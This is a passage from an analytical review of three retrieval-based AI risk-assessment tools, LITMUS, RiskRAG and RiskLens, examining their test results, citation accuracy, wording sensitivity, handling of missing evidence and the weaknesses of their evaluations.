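The developers of LITMUS used records from the AI Incident Database as test cases, though LITMUS itself does not search the database. A language model rewrote 200 incidents as short descriptions of planned systems, leaving out company names and any mention of the failure. No database lists risks that did not apply, so ChatGPT wrote 120 pairs that each matched a risk with an unrelated use. One paired environmental harm with an offline spell-checker that uses a fixed dictionary.

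The rewritten descriptions can still contain hints about the answer. For example, a report that Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights was rewritten to describe a system that "aims to detect and respond to traffic signals". A company describing a new product would not know to single out that function.

Tirupathi and colleagues compared the system with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that answered without retrieval. They tested both on two versions of each claim, one that the risk applied and one that it did not.

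| System and wording | Risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 | 0.92 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 | 0.87 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |

With the positive wording, retrieval made almost no difference to the verdicts. Both systems did better than a rule that calls every risk relevant, which would score 0.77. With the negative wording, LITMUS raised 44 fewer false alarms than GPT-OSS-120B but missed 23 risks that GPT-OSS-120B caught. If a missed risk is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm (44/23), the model without retrieval did better on this mix of cases, and in hazard analysis a missed hazard is usually much worse than a false alarm.

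At least 41 of LITMUS's 320 verdicts changed with the wording, although its F1 stayed at 0.91 and Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to the wording. Its missed risks rose from 4 to 23 and its false alarms fell from 33 to 11. For GPT-OSS-120B, at least 24 verdicts changed. LITMUS seems to favour whichever claim it receives, perhaps because the wording affects what the search finds, while GPT-OSS-120B leans towards finding a risk.

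### Real sources and weak support

Retrieval helped more clearly with citations. The researchers checked 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B gave for its verdicts, five for each of 15 uses. Only a third had the title of a real paper, and in 19% the author, year, venue and link were all correct. LITMUS takes its links from search results, so they lead to real pages.

A real page may still not support the claim, as with the legal research tools. To check this, three experts reviewed 50 of LITMUS's records. Where at least two of them gave the same answer, the majority agreed with LITMUS on whether the text was relevant in 38 of 47 records, and on whether it supported or contradicted the claim in 42 of 49. However, any two experts gave the same answer to the second question only 62% of the time, so the majority view is an unreliable standard.

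One of the paper's examples shows how weak the evidence for a risk can be. LITMUS gives a probability of 0.98 to the risk of exposure to toxic content from an AI system that analyses data from a fleet of vehicles. The evidence is a passage saying that training data from public websites probably contains toxic content, but nothing in the description suggests that the system was trained on such websites or writes text for anyone to read. A passage this general would support the same risk for almost any AI product, which may explain some of the false alarms.

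### Accurate models and the Zillow failure

With the positive wording, one of the four missed risks was the failure of Zillow Offers, a division of the American property company Zillow that bought and resold homes. Zillow closed the division after its software predicted prices inaccurately. The case is Incident 149 in the AI Incident Database, and the matching risk in the MIT taxonomy is lack of capability or robustness.

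The rewritten description was of a model that forecasts house prices and aims to give accurate and reliable estimates. LITMUS searched for evidence that lack of capability or robustness is a risk in such a model. It found a claim that machine learning had predicted house prices "with high levels of accuracy", labelled this a contradiction and rejected the risk.

The mistake is in the inference, so checking the citation would not have revealed it, and the retrieved statement may well be true. A paper can show that one model predicted prices well on one set of past sales. That would refute a claim that every such model is inaccurate, but the risk claim is only that a model like this could fail in use, for example when the market changes. Even a hundred successful models would not rule that out. Researchers also tend to publish the models that work, so a search for house-price prediction will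 find many successes whatever the risk.

Although a search for Zillow by name would have found the failure, removing the name was fair because a company assessing its own model before launch could not search for a failure that had not yet happened.

### When a search finds nothing

Unlike Zillow's risk, which had misleading evidence against it, other risks have hardly any evidence either way. The fact-checking software behind LITMUS separates claims that the evidence supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that it leaves undecided, with a probability near 0.5. LITMUS labels the last two groups "contradicting", so a new risk that nobody has written about gets the same verdict as one that researchers have studied and ruled out.

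How much a failed search should lower anyone's estimate of a risk depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let a be the chance of finding supporting text if the risk applies, and b the chance of finding it if the risk does not apply. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Suppose an assessor starts at 50% for each of two risks, and a search finds no incidents of either. For a well-studied risk such as discrimination, a might be 0.9 and b 0.2. The odds then fall to one eighth, and the probability drops to 11%. For a risk that few people have studied, a might be 0.1 and b 0.05. The probability then falls only to 49%, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the search.

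Tirupathi and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of risks from several AI agents interacting. Their system returned more non-supporting verdicts for these risks because the literature is thin, even where the risks applied. They advise users to read such cases as gaps in the evidence. A separate "undecided" verdict would be safer, since a busy reader may see only the word "contradicting". MIT's incident tracker has a similar weakness, because its lowest severity level, "Negligible", includes incidents for which nobody reported that type of harm.

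LITMUS probably missed the 23 risks with the negative wording because it found text that seemed to rule them out, as it did for Zillow. Missing evidence probably does not explain these misses. If the same rule applied, a search that found nothing would not have supported the claim that a risk was absent, and the risk would have stayed on the list.

### Risks borrowed from similar models

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) starts from an AI model and looks for risks already documented for similar models. Its main source is model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Of about 461,000 cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies of others. That left 2,672 different cards, and the researchers added 649 cases from the AI Incident Database.

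RiskRAG uses the description of a new model to find similar model cards and incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks from these sources in a standard form, drops those that do not apply to the new model and adapts others. For example, a card may list the risk that a model underrepresents cultures that use languages other than English. If the new model was trained on Chinese, GPT-4o changes this to languages other than Chinese. No source contains the adapted risk, so a strict check for unsupported statements would flag it, even though the inference is sensible and is what the user wants. The system then links each risk to likely uses and ways to reduce it, and prioritizes risks that have already caused harm.

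The researchers compared the retrieved risks with those that developers had listed on 215 popular cards. The version they chose, which used the ten most similar cards, found 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved were on the developers' lists. The other 80% included repeats, risks that did not apply, and real risks that the developers had left out, several of which the researchers found when they examined ten popular models. The 20% therefore does not measure how much the system got right or made up.

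In a first user study, 50 developers considered models for screening job applicants, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the risk sections of an ordinary model card. In a second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models, once with each kind of report. Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations for the number of risks and remedies and for the quality of the argument. Developers and designers scored significantly higher with RiskRAG, while the gain for media professionals could have been chance. Because the scoring counted risks, a longer list could raise scores even if some items did not apply.

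Rao and colleagues write that retrieval minimizes hallucinated risks, but they did not measure how many remained. They report one example, a warning that a model might create misleading images, even though the model could only turn images into text. Three authors rated the relevance of the risks for eight models at an average of 4.75 out of 5, but a relevant risk may still lack support in a source.

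### Matching products to past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) looks for past incidents that could happen again in a new product. The database's own team has begun similar work, described in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026). RiskLens takes its 2,034 incidents from a different collection, AIAAIC, which also relies mainly on news and trade media. It covers 10,443 products from Product Hunt, where companies announce new products.

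GPT-4o fills in eight fields for every product and incident, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. The system then ranks the incidents for a product by the score

s = σ(Σ β_i m_i + β_text × similarity + c)

Here m_i is 1 if the two have the same value in field i and 0 otherwise, β_i is the weight of that field, c is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The similarity term compares the vectors of the two descriptions. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, so a match in that field would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.76.

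For an email marketing tool, this method returned an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a search by text similarity alone returned one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. A language model then explains how each of the method's top five incidents might apply to the product, writes a scenario and suggests precautions.

GPT-4o rated the field-based suggestion above the one based on text similarity in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 85.3% of comparisons in a later test on newer products. But GPT-4o had also filled in the fields and provided the relevance ratings used to train the ranking, so the system may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. In a check by the researchers, a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 comparisons, which offers some reassurance.

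In the user study, 21 people familiar with AI drafted a risk assessment, used RiskLens and then revised their work. They rated the revised versions higher on all 11 measures, including confidence. The study had no control group, so they might also have rated a second attempt higher without the system. In response to their comments, the researchers added 13 fields, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the cause of the failure. GPT-4o then chose the system's suggestions 91.4% of the time, up from 86.2%. But the researchers had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the same comments, so the increase does not show that the suggestions improved.

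The three systems use retrieval in different ways, and none of the studies measured how much of a finished risk assessment was invented.

| | LITMUS | RiskRAG | RiskLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Open web | Model cards and incidents | Incidents |
| What it matches | Claim that a risk applies | Description of a model | Labelled fields and description of a product |
| Output | Verdict with sources | List of risks, uses and remedies | Past incidents with new scenarios |
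| Test of invented content | Citations of the model without retrieval only | None | None |

Hallucination would be harder to measure in a risk scenario than in a medical answer, because a scenario is meant to describe something that has not happened. An evaluator could still check whether the scenario's account of the past incident matches the record, and whether the new product has the features the scenario depends on. One participant in the RiskLens study noticed such a mismatch between an incident involving a breach of privacy and a scenario about someone realising that they had told an AI too much. The participant found the two "a little bit disconnected". Tang and colleagues recommend that future tools mark which parts are documented events and which are generated possibilities.
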